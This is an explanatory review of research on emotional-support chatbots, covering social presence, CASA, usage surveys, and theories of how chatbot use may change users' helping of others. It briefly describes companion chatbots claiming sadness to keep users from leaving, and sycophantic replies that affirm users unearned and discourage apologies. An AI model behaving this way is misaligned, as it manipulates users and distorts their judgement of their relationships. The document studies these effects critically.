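# Emotional-support chatbots, social presence and prosocial behaviour

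## What social presence, emotional support and prosocial behaviour mean

An emotional-support chatbot is a computer program that people talk to for comfort, company or advice about their feelings. Current ones run on large language models, which learn to produce fluent replies from very large amounts of text. Some firms sell these programs as friends or partners, but people more often seek support from the general-purpose assistants they already use for homework and email. Psychologists, communication researchers and computer scientists study how these conversations affect users, including how users go on to treat other people.

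Suppose a woman quarrels with an old friend who has pulled out of a holiday they had planned. That evening she types the story into a chatbot. It replies that the friend's behaviour was hurtful, asks how long the two have known each other, and mentions a similar quarrel she described in the spring. She feels understood and goes to bed calmer. The next day she may or may not ring the friend.

Feeling calmer and phoning her friend are different outcomes, so a study that measures one has not measured the other. It helps to ask separately whether she feels better, whether she spends time with people, and whether she does anything for them. A conversation might soothe her but also persuade her that only the friend owes an apology, and she might be moved to call by a conversation that left her uneasy. She could also call and chat for an hour without mentioning the holiday, which is time with a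 friend but hardly making amends.

Emotional support in a chatbot conversation consists of listening, reassurance, help in making sense of a feeling, and advice about what to do with it. Social presence is the user's feeling, while typing, that someone is there. Prosocial behaviour means helping other people, in this case after the conversation has ended.

### Social presence, from telephones to chatbots

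John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced the idea of social presence in 1976 in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications*, a book about how conversation changes when people talk by telephone or video link instead of face to face. The British Post Office, which then ran the country's telephones, funded the work. The book defines social presence by how salient each person is to the other while they communicate, and how salient their relationship becomes as a result. Salience means how strongly something stands out in one's awareness.

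Short and his co-authors treated social presence as a quality of the medium. They asked people to rate each medium on four seven-point scales: unsociable to sociable, insensitive to sensitive, cold to warm, and impersonal to personal. Kreijns, Xu and Weidlich (2021), in *Social Presence*, went back to the original theory and found that its underlying idea was how "real" the other person seems, but the scales measured people's attitude to the medium. The objection is a good one, because somebody can think the telephone a warm medium and still feel that the bank clerk on the line is barely there. It also applies to chatbots, since a user who rates a product "warm" hasn't said whether it feels like company.

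Later researchers defined presence by the user's experience instead of the equipment. In the 1990s, Charlotte Gunawardena found that students came to sense one another as real people even in a text-only computer conference. Joseph Walther argued that people adapt to limited media and, given time, can become as close through text as face to face. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) traces this change and reviews 152 studies. It also distinguishes social presence from telepresence, the feeling of being inside a virtual place, and from self-presence, the feeling that a virtual body is one's own.

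For chatbots, social presence is the feeling of being with another social being while using a medium or machine. Because presence is a feeling in the user, the other party need not be human. Frank Biocca and colleagues' definition includes any "human, animate, or artificial being".

Other work, at Stanford University, explains why a machine can produce this feeling. Dourish's review of *The Media Equation* describes how Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass combined their separate interests in how people respond to film and television and how they respond to computers. Reeves and Nass argued that people treat computers as social actors. *Computers are social actors* (Nass, Steuer and Tauber, 1994) gave the research programme its usual name, often shortened to CASA.

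In the experiment that became its standard example, a computer tutored people, tested them and then displayed a favourable assessment of its own teaching. Participants then answered 21 questions about how well it had done, a third of them on the same machine, a third on a computer across the room and a third on paper. Those who used the same machine gave kinder ratings, much as people soften their opinion of a lecture when the lecturer asks for it. The researchers had chosen experienced computer users, who had good reason to know that a machine doesn't need politeness, and the participants flatly denied having been polite to it.

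People who responded socially to computers did not believe the machines had feelings, but Nass (1992), in a talk titled *Computers Are Social Actors*, still called their behaviour anthropomorphism. By 2000 he had changed his mind, and in "Machines and Mindlessness" he and Moon argued that anthropomorphism cannot explain the results. They proposed that people have practised politeness and reciprocity so often that a few social cues trigger the habit, without requiring any belief about the machine. A social cue is any feature that prompts a social response, such as a name, a voice, emotional language or a memory of past talks. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* follows the psychologist B. J. Fogg in ranking interactive language, which makes up almost all of a chatbot, among the strongest cues.

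The two traditions are fairly easy to combine. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, a study of artificial health advisers, uses CASA to explain why cues trigger social responses and uses the term "social presence" for the resulting sense of another party.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original CASA study and found that people no longer treat a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for emerging technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* nevertheless expects CASA to hold for chatbots, because they are still new and have richer social cues than a desktop. If the effect depends on novelty, it should fade as chatbots become familiar, whereas familiarity should matter much less if the effect depends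 on social cues. The failed replication cannot settle which explanation is right, because a desktop computer is both familiar and poor in social cues.

### Presence, anthropomorphism, empathy and understanding

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or consciousness to something that is not human. The woman with the cancelled holiday anthropomorphises if she thinks the chatbot is sorry for her. She can feel accompanied without thinking this, just as Nass's participants were polite to the computer without thinking it cared how they treated it. Someone might also think a language model is conscious but not feel accompanied while it reformats a spreadsheet.

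Some definitions of social presence overlap with anthropomorphism. Biocca defines social presence in terms of awareness of "another sentient being", and Oh and colleagues write that it requires an entity that appears to be sentient. Read strictly, both definitions make some anthropomorphism part of social presence. If researchers adopt either one and find that presence and anthropomorphism rise together, the result follows partly from the definition.

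The empathy a system shows is a property of its words. "That sounds painful" is an empathic sentence whatever produced it. A stranger can judge that from a transcript without asking the user, who may read the same sentence and feel that nobody is there.

Actual understanding is different again, because it depends on whether the chatbot is right about the quarrel, and it has heard only one side. If the friend cancelled because her father fell ill and she could not bring herself to explain, even a very sensitive reply rests on a mistake. Researchers could test for this by asking the friend, but they usually record whether the user feels understood, which can increase without any gain in accuracy. For example, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measures "perceived understanding", which covers whether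 users felt connected and understood, and felt that the AI was aware of their thoughts and feelings.

### Kinds of chatbot and how many people use them

A companion chatbot is one that its maker sells, or its users treat, mainly as a friend, partner or source of company. The usual example is Replika, but Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, also qualifies. Kirk and colleagues estimate that such services, including Snapchat's My AI, have hundreds of millions of users. Purpose-built mental-health chatbots such as Wysa have a narrower job, typically leading users through exercises from talking therapies. Their designers also use social cues. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* discusses names, avatars and gestures as ways to make users more comfortable and trusting. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT do many tasks, and users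 choose to turn to them for emotional support.

Most people who turn to AI for emotional support or company use general-purpose assistants. In a survey of 2,028 UK adults by Kirk and colleagues, 33% said they had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those users, 68% had turned to general-purpose systems and only 5% to products designed for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to use it in these ways. The sample matched the census, but participants had also signed up for a month-long trial of talking to an AI, so it probably included few people who strongly dislike chatbots.

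American surveys give lower figures for adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* puts the share who use them for companionship at 4%. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, the share who use chatbots for emotional support or advice falls from 20% among adults under 30 to 2% among those 65 and over. Few respondents thought chatbots had affected their relationships for better or worse, though people may not always notice such effects.

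Among American teenagers the answer depends heavily on the question. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 for Pew in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four per cent used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Other counts run higher:

- Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a national survey by the Rithm Project in which 18% of teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support".
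- Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, reports that almost one in five adolescents had sought mental health advice from a chatbot.
- Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, gives a figure of four in five teenagers, but it covers schoolwork and emotional support together.
- Kirk and colleagues mention reports of companion use as high as 70%.

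Some of the spread may be real growth, but much of it surely comes from wording, since different people will say yes to questions about "companionship", "advice" and "support". Pew's 12% is the most conservative of these figures and the most clearly defined, but it excludes the youngest users. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports Common Sense Media data showing that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion.

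Logs of what people type give quite a different picture from surveys. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and covers the period from the product's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play another 0.4%, according to United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still about 47.5 million.

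The figure does not contradict the surveys, because a man who asks for recipes all year and talks about his feelings twice counts as a yes in a survey, but those two conversations are a tiny share of his logs. The figure also depends on how conversations are classified and counted. A request for help in wording an apology might be classed as writing or practical guidance. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds that conversations about relationships and personal reflection run longer than requests for a translation or an image, so counting messages gives them more weight than counting conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, classes 55% to 64% of them as personal, but that category includes everything outside work and coursework, from health questions to creative writing.

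### Prosocial behaviour and who benefits from it

Prosocial behaviour is action meant to benefit someone else, such as helping, donating, comforting or making amends. The definition depends on intent, so it includes failed attempts to help but not accidental benefits. Experimenters can rarely observe how people behave in daily life, so they use substitute measures, which differ mainly in how much the participant has to give up.

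Researchers can measure prosocial behaviour through small acts, commonly giving money. The experimenter pays participants a bonus, offers to pass some of it to a charity, and records how much they give. The experimenter can also count how many minutes a participant stays to do an unpaid task. In other experiments, somebody asks for a favour or drops a pile of papers, and the experimenter notes who helps.

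A prosocial intention is only a stated willingness to act, usually given as a number on a scale. Stating it takes no effort, and people tend to think well of their future selves. Willingness to apologise is generally measured this way. Researchers at Stanford did so in a paper in *Science* whose title accurately uses the term "prosocial intentions"; *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the work. Willingness to apologise is close to what matters in the quarrel over the holiday, and closer than a gift to charity would be. But the measure makes sense only where the participant was at least partly at fault, because somebody who did nothing wrong has nothing to apologise for.

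Who gets the help also matters. Some studies look at kindness to the chatbot itself. In one of the CASA experiments, American users did more for a computer that had helped them than for a different computer. That is good evidence of a social response, but it is doubtful that anyone benefited. Other studies offer strangers or charities as the beneficiary, because a laboratory can supply them easily and every participant faces the same choice. People the user already knows are the hardest to study, because experimenters can't readily supply them and each relationship has its own history of favours and grudges.

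Evidence about how people treat one beneficiary is a poor guide to how they treat another. The woman in the example might thank the chatbot and give two pounds to a food bank but still not make the call. Researchers call it spillover when an interaction with a chatbot changes how a person later treats other people. The donation or the call would be spillover if the conversation prompted it, but thanking the chatbot would not.

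### Statistical terms

Random assignment matters because it lets researchers test what causes a change. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so a survey that finds heavy users lonelier doesn't show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. When chance decides who gets which treatment, the groups should be alike on average in loneliness, age and everything else, even things nobody measured. Researchers can then attribute a later difference to the treatment if it is too large to be chance. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, for instance, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day.

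Studies use different questionnaires, and a two-point change on one means nothing on another. Researchers therefore often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average:

effect = (average in treatment group − average in comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Zhao and colleagues compared changes from the start of the study in this way and found that loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 would move someone in the middle of 100 people ranked by score past about four of them, and a shift of 0.5 would move them past 19. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

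Mediation means that a treatment changes a middle step, which in turn changes the outcome. For example, giving up AI may have reduced loneliness because people spent more time socialising. To test this, researchers estimate how much the treatment changed the middle step (*a*) and how strongly that step is associated with the outcome among people who had the same treatment (*b*). The product *a* × *b* is the indirect effect. Zhao and colleagues estimated an indirect effect of −0.025 standard deviations through time spent socialising, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) from −0.057 to −0.001. The interval only just excludes zero, and they present the analysis as exploratory.

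Random assignment does not fully solve the problem of causation in mediation analysis. Participants were randomly assigned to give up AI, which supports a causal reading of *a*, the effect of giving up AI on going out, but how much they went out was not randomized. People whose loneliness was easing anyway may have been the ones who accepted invitations, and *b* would then wrongly count their improvement as an effect of going out. The same problem arises whenever an experiment gives a chatbot a name or a warm voice and concludes that social presence made its users more generous, because the experimenter does not assign how much social presence each user feels.

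## Theories of why a chatbot's presence could raise or lower helping

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot one evening after her friend pulls out of a holiday. She might ring the friend the next morning because the chatbot showed her how to open an awkward conversation, or because she had calmed down. If she doesn't ring, she may have decided that she was in the right, or the chatbot may have given her all the company she wanted. These causal explanations imply different things about which users will change and under what conditions, so experiments can distinguish between them. Some depend heavily on the user's feeling that someone is there, and others hardly at all.

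### Learning by example and by practice

People can learn to help by watching others do it. Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory holds that they can pick up a behaviour without being rewarded for copying it. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, apply this theory to chatbots and voice assistants. They suggest that a polite, patient assistant could be a model, especially for children. Adults might also learn this way, for example by reading dozens of chatbot replies that ask a question before offering an opinion, and then doing the same with a friend.

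People copy chatbots to some extent. Guingrich and Graziano cite research in which Replika users' writing grew more like their chatbot's over time. But copying phrasing takes no effort and may help nobody, so this is weak evidence that imitating chatbots leads people to help others.

Practice, unlike imitation, requires the user to do the comforting. Kumar and colleagues built a platform called Lend an Ear, on which 968 people practised supporting an AI that played someone with a problem. According to pilyoung's *What AI May Teach Us About Expressing Empathy*, personalised coaching made them better at encouraging the other person to say more, among other skills. Someone who opens ChatGPT for comfort gets much less of this practice, because the chatbot supplies the sympathy. Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, favour AI that trains people to empathise.

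Experimenters could separate the effects of imitation and practice by having one group read an empathic conversation and another group write the empathic side of it. If seeing an example is enough, both groups should later comfort a real person better than a control group. If people need practice, only the writers should improve much.

Practice can also lead people to treat others worse. Guingrich and Graziano contrast it with relief, in which doing something to a chatbot leads a person to do less of it to people. A man who shouts at his chatbot would come home calmer if relief were at work, but with practice he would shout more at home, because he had got used to shouting at something that answers politely. They think practice is much more likely, partly because older research found that venting anger often increases aggression. They also cite a study of 18 families who used a voice assistant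 for an average of 58 weeks. One parent reported that a son shouted at people when they didn't listen, apparently expecting them to respond as the Google device did.

This is reasonable evidence about tone of voice in children, but it does not establish that adults who thank a chatbot for a year become more likely to do favours that take time and effort, such as helping a neighbour move house.

### Carry-over theory

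Practice with a machine might stay with the machine. People who swear at a printer don't generally go on to swear at colleagues, and Guingrich and Graziano's carry-over theory tries to explain why a chatbot could be different. The argument runs as follows:

1. Humanlike features, such as a face or fluent conversation, lead the user to attribute a mind to the chatbot.
2. That attribution activates a schema, a mental model that the user normally applies to people.
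3. The user behaves in some way towards the chatbot, kindly or otherwise, while the schema is active.
4. The next encounter with a person activates the same schema, and the recent behaviour comes with it.

A user who sees the chatbot only as a tool never reaches the second step, so little should carry over. In this theory, anthropomorphism should therefore increase both the benefits of practising kindness and the harms of practising contempt. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano add the desire to connect with others to the start of the chain, because people with this desire anthropomorphise more. Their 21-day trial found no overall effect on social health, though users who anthropomorphised more reported larger effects on their relationships.

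A game experiment by Velez and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, gives the theory some support. The 184 participants played a video game with a partner they believed to be either a person or a computer, and then could share game credits with a stranger. Players who thought a person had treated them kindly were more generous to the stranger. When players thought a computer had treated them kindly, they expected less in return from the stranger and gave fewer credits. The computer player was far less humanlike than a current chatbot, and Guingrich and Graziano expect modern systems to activate the human schema more readily. That is plausible, but the experiment is evidence that kindness from a partner known to be a machine can fail to make people more generous to others.

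The theory is hard to test because people may attribute a mind to a chatbot without admitting it. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment in which Banks showed each of 469 people one of four agents named Ray, three of them machines and one human. Participants explained Ray's behaviour in standard tests of reasoning about other minds, and also answered directly whether Ray had a mind. They often explained the humanlike machines' behaviour in mental terms, but doing so did not correlate with saying that Ray had a mind. Similarly, Nass's participants were polite to a computer but denied it. If the attribution that matters is implicit, a questionnaire about chatbot consciousness may miss it, and a null result would be weak evidence against the theory.

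The amplifier theory also doesn't specify whether the effects will be good or bad, so almost any pattern of large effects among anthropomorphisers would seem to fit it. A proper test would have to specify the direction beforehand. Researchers could randomly assign users to a chatbot with many social cues or a plain one, then randomly assign users within each group to treat it kindly or curtly. If the theory is right, the gap in later helping between kind and curt users should be wider where the chatbot seemed more human.

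A finding by Kim and McGill, which the 2025 paper cites, fits this scheme badly. People who watched a robot dance were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who watched a robot move objects, although nobody in the experiment had practised cruelty. Perhaps seeing a machine as slightly human leads people to see other people as slightly more like machines. If so, anthropomorphism could lower helping even among users who are always kind to their chatbots.

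### Restored mood and the need for company

Comfort from a chatbot might increase helping without teaching the user anything. People who feel rejected tend to help less, and one explanation is that rejection flattens their mood and dulls their empathy. If so, anything that lifts their mood should make them more helpful again.

Tai, Zheng and Narayanan (2011), in *Touching a Teddy Bear Mitigates the Negative Effects of Social Exclusion*, tested whether an object that offers comfort but no conversation could increase helping. They gave 181 students false personality feedback, which predicted a lonely future for some. The students then evaluated a teddy bear, either holding it on their laps or looking at it from arm's length, and the experimenter asked them to volunteer for up to three further experiments. Among students told to expect loneliness, those who held the bear volunteered for an average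 of 1.10 experiments, compared with 0.48 for those who only looked at it. Holding it made no significant difference among students given happier forecasts. In a second experiment with 95 students, the researchers told some that no one in their group had chosen to work with them. Of these students, those who then touched the bear gave more of a $10 sum to an anonymous stranger than those who did not, and positive emotion statistically accounted for the effect.

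If chatbots work like the bear, they should increase helping among people who feel rejected, such as the woman with the cancelled holiday, and have little effect on everyone else.

In four experiments reported in *Products as Pals*, Mourey, Olson and Yoon (2017) found that people who had just experienced exclusion were less willing to act prosocially after interacting with humanlike products than with products that did not seem alive. They argue that people who feel left out try to reconnect, sometimes by helping others, and that a product that partly satisfies the need for company removes that reason to help. They traced the effect to a need for social assurance and found that good mood did not explain it.

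Both results could be right, because people help for more than one reason. The students in Tai's experiments knew they would never deal with the stranger again, so they were very unlikely to be trying to make a friend. A chatbot might increase that sort of giving by cheering people up, while reducing favours done in the hope of closeness. Mourey and colleagues also found that reminding people that a product was not alive made it less able to satisfy social needs. One test would therefore be to remind people that the chatbot is a machine. If helping fell because the chatbot provided company, the reminder should restore it. The reminder should matter less if the chatbot increases helping by improving mood, since the students in Tai's experiments already knew the bear was not alive.

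A chatbot may not satisfy the need to belong as fully as a friend does. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that human empathy carries information about closeness and future commitment, which effortless, automated empathy does not. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht recounts a similar argument from the neuroscientist Anat Perry, that people's empathy makes the recipient feel special because people are often tired, biased or busy. On this view, the woman could feel soothed by the chatbot and still want to know whether her friend cares about her.

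### Whether a chatbot counts as an audience

People are often more generous when someone is watching. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, studied this with 140 Chinese undergraduates. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the recipient has to accept the division. Each student received an envelope containing 10 yuan and could give any part of it to a student from a poor family who had been injured in a car accident. Half sealed the envelope and dropped it in a box. The others handed it to the experimenter, who recorded the amount. Beforehand, half of each group had watched a clip from *The Experiment*, a film about guards dominating prisoners, to arouse a desire for power. The rest had watched a nature documentary.

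| Average donation, in yuan out of 10 | Experimenter recorded it | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Power film | 5.71 | 2.91 |
| Nature documentary | 3.60 | 3.14 |

Averaged across the films, students gave about 4.7 yuan when the experimenter recorded the gift and 3.0 when he did not. Almost all the difference came from those who had watched the power film. After the documentary, the gap was 0.46 yuan, about 0.16 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance with 35 students in each group. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to reputation, arguing that people who want influence give when giving will impress someone. They call the experimenter's attendance "social presence", but they varied whether a real person was there and kept a record, and did not measure whether students felt they had company.

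Canigueral and Hamilton (2019), in *Being watched and prosocial behaviour*, came closer to isolating the effect of believing that one is being watched. All their participants communicated with a video clip of a woman, but those who believed it was a live feed and that she could see them tended to make more prosocial choices. The same design would suit chatbot studies, where all users would see the same text and differ only in whether they thought anyone would learn what they chose.

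A chatbot probably makes a poor audience, at least by default. Reputation matters because other people remember and talk, and most users have no reason to think a chatbot will gossip. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), note that people often disclose more to virtual agents than to people because they worry less about being judged. That should also weaken a chatbot's effect on generosity, since an audience is effective only if people care about its judgement. However, Guingrich and Graziano cite a study in which people gave more socially desirable answers to a humanlike avatar than to a text chatbot. Giving such answers is easier than giving money away, but the result suggests that some machines make people care how they come across.

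Timing is another difficulty, because the students gave their money with the experimenter in front of them, whereas the woman will make her call, if she makes it, after closing the app. A chatbot that remembered the quarrel and would ask about it that evening might extend the effect. The theory's distinctive prediction is that helping rises only when the user expects the chatbot to learn of the choice, however warm the conversation was.

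### Displacement and the drive to give care

The most familiar theory of how chatbots could reduce helping is displacement. An evening with a chatbot can replace an evening with friends, and people who see their friends less have fewer chances to notice when one of them needs something. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) describe loneliness as a signal, like hunger, that motivates people to accept invitations and have difficult conversations. A chatbot that soothes loneliness may also remove that motivation.

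If chatbots reduce helping only by displacing time with other people, their users should help less in total but just as much per hour spent with others. To test this, researchers would need diaries of both contact and help. They would also need to randomly assign chatbot use, because feeling less connected can predict later use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found this pattern for social chatbots in a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults.

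Most discussion of companion chatbots concerns the comfort users receive, but De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, also considers the care they give. Attachment theory describes an inborn tendency to seek comfort from reliable figures when distressed, and a caregiving system that moves people to protect and comfort someone who seems vulnerable. De Freitas points out that companion chatbots can express needs of their own as well as offer comfort. A companion that claims to be sad when the user says goodnight gives her two reasons to stay, because leaving would mean both losing a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need her.

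De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture" and argues that it could be a separate way for chatbots to replace human contact. Users might want company as much as ever but direct their care to the chatbot. He thinks adolescents and older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable. Two predictions follow. First, making users more attached to a companion, for instance through personalisation, should make its displays of distress more effective at keeping them in the conversation. Second, feelings of responsibility or guilt towards the AI should help explain why heavy users see less of people, even after researchers account for how much comfort the users seek. The second prediction is a mediation claim and has the usual weakness that researchers don't randomly assign the mediator, in this case guilt.

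De Freitas's argument depends on care being scarce. Time and money are scarce, but willingness to care may not be, and practice theories imply that looking after a chatbot could strengthen the habit of caring. Hu Li's group at the Institute of Psychology in Beijing takes roughly that view. Cultivating empathy towards AI may promote prosocial attitudes even though the AI feels nothing, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Propose "Human–AI Empathy Loop" to Build Emotionally Intelligent Artificial Agents* (2025). An experiment could test the two views by giving one group a needy companion and another a supportive one for the same amount of conversation time, then measuring how much each group helps people. The group with the needy companion should help less if De Freitas's account is right and more if the practice account is right.

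### Offloading, affirmation and comparison

Empathy offloading can reduce helping even among people who never use a chatbot. Someone who sees a colleague in distress may feel less obliged to console her if he believes an AI system could do it. The effect depends on his belief in the system's ability, not on whether he senses its presence. In the experiments in *Go Cry to GPT* (Shastry and Gray, 2026), people who thought AI more capable of empathy became less willing to empathise with others and spent less time comforting them.

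PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes a laboratory task unrelated to empathy. Participants felt less in control of stopping a moving shape when a virtual agent called Bobby could also stop it. This loss of control disappeared when Bobby was on the screen but could only watch. If the same applies to chatbots, people should offload comforting only onto an AI that could plausibly do it, and a friendly AI without that ability should not reduce their sense of duty.

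Unearned affirmation affects how users judge their own conduct. For example, a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel but leaves out the sharp message she sent first, and it replies that her anger makes sense. Her doubts about her own behaviour fade, and she no longer sees a reason to apologise. Inzlicht and colleagues warned in 2024 that unconditional empathy could enable harmful behaviour, including exploitation of people close to the user. Zohar and colleagues argue that good friends supply corrective feedback. In March 2026 *Science* published a comment, *In defense of social friction*, on how sycophantic AI distorts social judgement and behaviour.

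Affirmation should reduce apologies and repairs in quarrels where the user was partly at fault, but there is no obvious reason for it to reduce gifts to a food bank. On this account, warmth without affirmation should do no harm. A chatbot could sympathise with the woman's disappointment and still ask what her friend might have been going through. If that version reduced amends as much as the flattering one, affirmation would be the wrong explanation.

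The remaining theory is that chatbots affect helping because users compare other people with them. Unlike a friend, a chatbot doesn't get tired or turn the conversation to its own life. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that users who get used to "indefatigable empathy" may think less of the more restrained empathy people offer. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, found something similar with creative work. In two experiments with 1,261 participants in total, those who had worked with an AI rated work attributed to another person more negatively than those who had worked with a supposed human. The result held even when participants believed the other person would never see the rating.

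Rating a stranger's creative work lower is different from giving up on a friend. To test whether the idea applies to support, researchers could have participants talk with either a patient chatbot or a brusque one, then ask them all to rate the same slightly clumsy message from a friend. If people compare the friend with the chatbot, those who talked with the patient one should rate the message lower. They should then help less because the relationship seems less worth the trouble, even if they have as much time for friends as before.

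### Shastry and Inzlicht on the future of kindness

Shastry, Fernandes and Gray (2025) combine several of these mechanisms in a pessimistic forecast, *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*. They argue that kindness in relationships centres on exchanging empathy, and that AI will interrupt this exchange for both those who seek empathy and those who give it. People seeking empathy find it awkward to ask, or expensive if they need a therapist, and often get advice they didn't want, so they will turn to a chatbot that is always available and reliably compassionate. The people who would have comforted them will be glad to leave the tiring work to AI. Shastry, Fernandes and Gray predict that once both sides rely on AI, the exchange will disappear, along with the kindness it created. They allow one exception, in which people use AI only to reinforce human empathy.

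The year before, Inzlicht and his co-authors had argued more hopefully that human welfare could improve if AI helps more people feel heard. People tire of empathising and tend to favour their own group, but ChatGPT did neither in the researchers' informal tests. Inzlicht has since objected to critics who seem to him to dismiss empathic AI more from alarm than on evidence, and has compared their worry to earlier moral panics about technology.

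The two sides share some concerns. *In praise of empathic AI* lists outsourced empathy among the risks and compares it with losing one's sense of direction through overuse of GPS. By 2026, Inzlicht, Zohar and Bloom were arguing that frictionless companionship could crowd out friendship. Inzlicht differs from Shastry and colleagues mostly in how certain he is. He treats the loss of kindness as a possibility to investigate, while they say it will happen unless people change how they use the technology.

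The main question is whether a conversation with a chatbot replaces one between people. Zohar and colleagues give the example of an 85-year-old widow without family or friends, who has no such conversation to replace. A teenager with a patient sister, however, might talk to the chatbot instead of her. Shastry and colleagues' argument about the sister's incentives is persuasive, but a giver making less effort in an experiment is very far from kindness disappearing. For that to happen, seekers would have to stop asking, givers would have to not redirect their effort elsewhere, and both changes would have to last. Inzlicht is right that this conclusion goes beyond the data. The case for benefits has the same gap, though, since much of the evidence in his 2024 paper concerned how empathic the machine's words seemed, and hardly any concerned what people did for one another months later.

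### Predictions and tests

| Path | Distinctive prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by example | Reading an empathic conversation is enough | Skill at comforting a real person, readers against writers |
| Practice | Mainly those who write the supportive replies improve | The same task, with ratings from the person in distress |
| Restored mood | Rejected users give more, even to strangers they will never meet | Mood, then anonymous giving |
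| Satisfied need for company | Rejected users do fewer favours for potential friends; a reminder that the chatbot is a machine reverses this | Favours offered, with and without the reminder |
| Being watched | Giving rises only if the chatbot will learn of the choice | Donations, disclosed against private |
| Displacement | Total help falls; help per hour of company does not | Diaries of contact and help |
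| Capture of caregiving | A needy companion reduces help more than a supportive one | Help to people after equal time with each |
| Empathy offloading | Even non-users comfort less if they think AI can do it | Minutes spent comforting someone |
| Unearned affirmation | Amends fall where the user was partly at fault; warmth alone has no such effect | Apologies actually sent |
| Comparison | The same human message seems worse after a patient chatbot | Ratings of one fixed message |
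| Carry-over as amplifier | Kind and unkind habits both spread more from a chatbot that seems to have a mind | Later helping, by assigned conduct and social cues |

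## Experiments on what makes a chatbot feel present and comforting

Several theories of how chatbots affect prosocial behaviour start with a user who feels that the chatbot is present, or whose mood improves during the conversation. Experimenters can produce either feeling within about ten minutes, mostly by changing how the chatbot words its replies. But wording that makes a chatbot feel present doesn't always comfort people, and some users may relax because they think nobody is there to judge them.

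### Social cues and how developers build them

The easiest way to add social cues is through the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally don't see. For example, "You are Maya, a warm and curious friend" gives the model a name and much of a persona. Fine-tuning takes more work, because the developer trains an existing model further on example conversations until it writes in the chosen style without instructions. Replika, for instance, ran in 2023 on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 adapted for conversation, according to *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), and also had a voice and an avatar. Kirk and colleagues instead adjust the model's internal activity to raise or lower relationship-seeking behaviour by degrees.

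The interface, meaning the program around the model, displays the picture or avatar, turns text into speech and controls how long the user waits for a reply. A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations, so the interface usually saves notes about the user and adds the relevant ones to the prompt when she returns. In augmented reality, it draws the avatar over the view from the phone's camera, so the character seems to be sitting on the user's own sofa.

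A chatbot can give many social cues without a large language model. In *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, Lee and Hahn (2024) built a scripted chatbot named Allen, with a human-like picture. Allen wrote "I", said hello and goodbye, made small talk and varied its acknowledgements between "Okay", "Ok" and "I see". Three dots appeared for one to six seconds before each message, depending on its length. Separate software guessed from the participant's text which emotion she felt and who her trouble involved, such as her mother or a friend, so that Allen's next line could refer to it.

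Researchers can stage response times to make prepared answers seem live. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) prepared all the partner's answers in advance but wanted participants to believe that a live partner was typing. They kept participants in a virtual waiting room for 50 seconds, then added a delay of 3 to 10 seconds after five of the eight questions. Of the 359 people recruited for the first experiment, they excluded only six for doubting the cover story.

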